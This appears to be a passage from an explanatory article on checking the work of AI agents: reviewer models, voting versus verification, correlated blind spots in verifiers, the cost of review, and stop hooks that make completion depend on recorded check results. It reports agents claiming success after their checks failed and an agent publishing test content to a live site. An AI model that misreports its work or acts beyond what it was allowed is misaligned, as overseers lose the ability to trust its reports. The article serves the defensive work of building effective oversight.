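| A separate, cheaper model | 5.9–9.5 points | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9–6.6 points | 1.00–1.04× |

The separate reviewer was better value, partly because its tokens cost less than those of most of the agents it reviewed. The agent also needs enough time to fix what the reviewer finds. In one run, the reviewer correctly found that a program didn't clean up after a cancelled task, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had finished the repair.

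On the terminal tasks, the researchers then bought more of the same review.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Extra cost per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | |
| One reviewer, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | About $5, compared with one round |
| One reviewer, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | About $32, compared with two rounds |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | About $5, compared with one reviewer |

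The half-point gain from the last two rounds could be chance, since the set had only 31 tasks. On these figures, four reviewers working in parallel got nearly the same result as four rounds with less work, because the agent revised once instead of four times.

Choosing which steps to check can save more than choosing how often to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a procedure that scores an agent's next action and compares it with alternatives. The agent solved 76.0% of SWE-bench Verified at 2.32 times the normal cost when the procedure was applied to every step, and 76.6% at 1.29 times the normal cost when it was applied to 4% of steps. Models that decide for themselves when to check don't choose this well, since they tend to reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, as Long and colleagues also found.

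### Checking one answer or producing several

The money spent on review could instead pay for more attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is higher than the chance for a single attempt by 13.0 percentage points with GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 with Claude Fable 5.1. Getting that gain requires picking the right attempt. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of nine coding agents and found that six don't try to do this, because they work only by revising a single attempt.

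When answers are short enough to compare, the simplest way to choose is a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with checking at equal compute. In the checking method, the model wrote *S* solutions, checked each one *V* times and submitted the solution with the best average verdict. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then:

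compute = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

When each check is twice as long as a solution, generating four solutions and checking each one eight times takes as much compute as generating 68 solutions without checking them. Earlier comparisons counted only the solutions, which made checking seem to take little compute.

| Model and problems | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
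| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check; competition maths | 8× | 128× for a 3.8% gain |
| Llama 3.3 70B; competition maths | 4× | 64× for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model; harder competition maths | 4× | 16× for a 2.5% gain |

For the smallest model, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checking became worthwhile only after generating that many. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be in the minority. Once checking was worthwhile, the best number of solutions grew as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as compute to the power 0.39. Sixteen times as much compute should therefore go toward about five times as many solutions and three times as many checks of each. A later paper, *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), finds that checkers that only output a score are more practical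 at realistic compute budgets than ones that write out their reasoning.

These crossover points come from old models and from problems with a single short answer. Two correct programs or letters rarely match word for word, so a plain vote, which counts matching answers, doesn't work for them. The balance also changes when the check runs the work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tested a search that makes up to eight attempts at a bug and runs the agent's own test on each patch, then again with the patch removed to confirm that the patch made the difference. The search solved 264 of 500 issues (52.8%), compared with 234 (46.8%) for eight plain attempts, and used 48.1% as many steps. Without the second run, it solved 47.4%, close to the rate for plain attempts.

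### What another pass can find

Suppose a check finds 60 of 100 wrong results. If each pass has an independent 60% chance of finding each remaining error, three passes leave 100 × 0.4³, or about 6. But suppose instead that the check can't find 30 of the errors at all, and finds each of the other 70 with probability 6/7. The first pass would still find about 60, so you couldn't tell the two cases apart from that result alone.

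| Passes | Wrong results left, independent passes | Wrong results left, 30 invisible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 |

If there are *B* invisible errors and *D* visible ones, and each pass finds each remaining visible error with probability *q*, the expected number left after *k* passes is *B* + *D*(1 − *q*)^*k*. More passes can't bring this below *B*. Neither can repairing every rejected result, because the invisible errors never get rejected. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) derives this limit for systems that send rejected work to a stronger model.

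*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case, in which errors range from easy to nearly impossible to find. Each pass removes the easier ones, so the errors left for later passes are the ones most likely to be missed. In one example, half the work is correct, the check never rejects correct work, and each pass finds 70% of errors on average. If the passes were independent, 99.8% of the work accepted by all five passes would be correct. With a moderate correlation between passes, 95.3% would be.

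A user can tell which case applies by running the check twice on about 100 results known to be wrong. These should be the agent's own errors, since planted ones are often easier to see. If the passes are independent, the second will find about 24 of the 40 errors the first missed. If the check can never find 30 of the 100 errors, the second pass will find only about 9 of those 40. Han shows that two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation, but telling an error the check never finds from one it finds 3% of the time takes many more verdicts. Han has so far tested the method only on simulated data.

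False alarms also accumulate. If each pass wrongly flags 10% of correct lists at random, three passes flag 27% of them at least once. When a single flag is enough to reject a result, extra passes can therefore remove correct work faster than wrong work. In another of Han's examples, reliability peaks at 78.7% after five passes and drops to 62.3% after twenty.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured the invisible errors in real models. They had models score their own solutions repeatedly and counted how often a wrong solution scored at least as high as a correct one. If *p* is the probability of this for a given pair, it splits into two parts:

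*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Part of the error comes from verdicts that change from one try to the next, and averaging over many tries reduces it. Another part comes from the model making the same misjudgement every time. After 20 rounds of scoring, the error from repeated misjudgements made up 66–87% of the total and had barely fallen since the tenth round.

One of the maths problems asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer was 1/576, but 67 of 128 solutions gave 576 because they assumed that each number was greater than 1. Only 45 were correct, so a majority vote would have chosen 576. When the model scored one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 tries. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 tries. In one of those groups, a solution with the answer 1/576 led the model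 to examine the assumption. Side-by-side scoring gave the model something new to compare the answer with, while repeating the solo check did not.

Using a different model as the judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the small Qwen3.5-4B's solutions in place of Qwen3.5-4B itself, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on maths and from 0.23 to 0.13 on code. GPT-OSS-20B is also the stronger model, which probably explains much of the improvement. Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

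In the example with 30 invisible errors, a second pass removes 9 of the remaining 40, and further passes can remove at most one more. Comparing the work with the company's policy removes 20 even if it catches only half of the 40, so it removes more errors than any number of repeat passes.

### When a review pays

A review pays when:

gain in accuracy × loss from a wrong result > cost of the review

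Of the 100 invoice lists in the earlier example, 60 are correct at first. If the agent reviews and repairs them alone, at an assumed €0.20 per list, 69 end up correct, a gain of 9 points. If a person instead checks all 30 alarms, at €5 each, and resolves them correctly, all 24 detected errors get fixed and no correct list gets spoiled. The gain is then 24 points and the cost is €1.70 per list.

| | Draft list that is easy to redo | Reminders already sent to customers |
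|---|---|---|
| Assumed loss from a wrong result | €2 | €2,000 |
| Agent reviews alone, €0.20 | Saves €0.18, doesn't pay | Saves €180, pays |
| Person handles the alarms, €1.70 | Saves €0.48, doesn't pay | Saves €480, pays |

The agent's review breaks even at a loss of about €2.20. To decide whether to add the person, the company should compare only the extra cost with the extra gain. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for choosing between levels of checking. Adding the person costs another €1.50 and gains 15 percentage points, so this is worthwhile when the loss exceeds €10.

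*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured the quantities in this rule for customer service. After each simulated retail conversation, the model that had handled it read up to eight of the last messages and could reject the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, at about $0.008 per conversation, or roughly two cents per wrong result caught. Handling the 16 false alarms would cost more than that, but the check is still worth running unless a false alarm costs more than about five times as much as accepting a wrong result. In a small test on airline jobs, the check rejected 7 of 17 correct results, so the ratio doesn't carry over to other work.

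The rejection came after the agent had acted, so any refund it had wrongly issued remained in place. When an action is irreversible, review reduces the loss only if it happens before the action.

A verdict is also worthless if it can't change what happens next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for agents deciding whether to rely on stored information. If an error would do little harm, the agent should go ahead without checking. If it would do a lot of harm and the check is weak, even a pass doesn't justify going ahead. In the invoice example, 23% of the lists that pass the agent's review are wrong. If each wrong list costs €2,000, the expected loss is €460 per passed list. If an accountant can check a list thoroughly for €60, the company should pay for that whether or not the list passes the agent's review. The agent's review is then useful only for the errors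 it repairs before the accountant's check.

A good review is more valuable on a long job. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) applies the earlier accuracy formula to each step of a chain. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time. A review with the invoice job's detection and repair rates raises this to about 69% if it spoils only 1 in 50 of the steps it wrongly flags, but lowers it to 42% if it spoils half of them. The paper's data don't yet show whether reviews help most on long chains.

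### An order for the checks

Checks that use little compute should run first because they reduce the work left for those that use more. *LatentSift* (2026) starts with 16 candidate patches per task and uses execution to discard most of them, so a model judges only about four. This cut the total from about 600,000 tokens per task to 305,000.

| Check | When to run it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
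| Fixed rules | Always, after every change | It rejects valid work, or approves things that need judgement |
| Running the work | Whenever a safe copy is available | The agent's tests pass, but cases with known answers fail |
| The request, requirement by requirement | Before every report of completion | Every requirement is "met", and the only evidence is that a script ran |
| A separate reviewer or a batch comparison | When the possible loss exceeds the break-even point | Most alarms are false, or a second run finds few of the errors that the first missed |

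The check in the first row fails without warning when someone turns a judgement into a rule. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days. If it is also used to check whether a conflict is "material", it may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will have assessed whether the firm complied.

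Agents tend to put off running their work. In the study of review designs by Zhang and colleagues, only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns led to a recognised check before the next edit. Reminders after edits raised average accuracy on terminal tasks by 3.5 to 5.4 points and reduced output, but on SWE-bench Verified one version gained 3.6 points and the other lost 0.3. The reminders didn't ensure that agents checked the right thing. For example, when DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query, it confirmed that the output was unchanged but missed the speed requirement. The third check in the table is meant to catch this kind of error.

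Separate reviewers suit errors that are visible in a single piece of work. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and said it was done. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed that line, and the agent corrected the pattern. Errors that appear only across several items, such as the harsher letters, need a batch comparison. A search for faults should come last because it costs more than an ordinary review, about twice as much in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. After any repair, the agent should repeat the checks, starting with the fixed rules.

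### Making completion depend on recorded results

An agent told to run the checks before finishing still has to remember the instruction, choose the right command and report the result correctly. *The agent said it ran the checks* (Sarajčić, 2026), a note by a software developer, instead recommends a *stop hook*, a program that runs the checks automatically whenever the agent tries to finish. The job ends if the checks pass; otherwise the agent receives the output and has to continue.

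Whether a job counts as complete has to depend on the recorded result of its checks. Sarajčić found that Codex could report a completed turn and return exit code 0, the usual signal for success, after its checks had failed and it had used up its retries. A system that read only the exit code would have accepted the work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44%. Jarmak's rule is that an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark it as complete.

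If work can still go out after a review rejects it, the review is only advice. Jarmak considers a gate effective only if it changes what can happen next, and ties each verdict to the exact version of the work, the version of the check and the environment in which the check ran. A company can test its gate by submitting an invoice list with a known error and seeing whether the job can still be marked complete.

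The hook should run on a copy. Under one of the review designs, Kimi-K2.7-Code was told to recheck a website's publishing system. It published test content, left it there and failed the task. The hook also needs a limit on retries, after which it should mark the job as unverified and pass it to a person. Sarajčić notes that even a working hook doesn't show that the tests are good or cover the right things.

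### The invoice job in order

The costs in this table are rough multiples of the cost of one model call. They assume that a model call costs about 100 times as much as applying a fixed rule, which is the ratio in *HALLMARK*.

| Error | First check that finds it | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comma in "Holt, Berg & Co." | Fixed rule: every row has six fields | 0.01 |
| Script stops at a missing due date | Running it on all of June's invoices | 0.01 |
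| Dollar amounts at today's rate | Request check, with the company's policy as the reference | 1 |
| Reminders to customers with open disputes | Request check, comparing the letters with the dispute register | 1 |
| Harsher letters to customers with foreign names | Batch comparison: ten drafts under each of two names | 20 |

The last check costs about 2,000 times as much as the first, but at a few cents per call, it still costs no more than a euro or two. Finding the policy and getting access to the dispute register cost more. Once someone has scripted the rate rule and connected the register, the hook can run both request checks as fixed rules on every future list for almost nothing.
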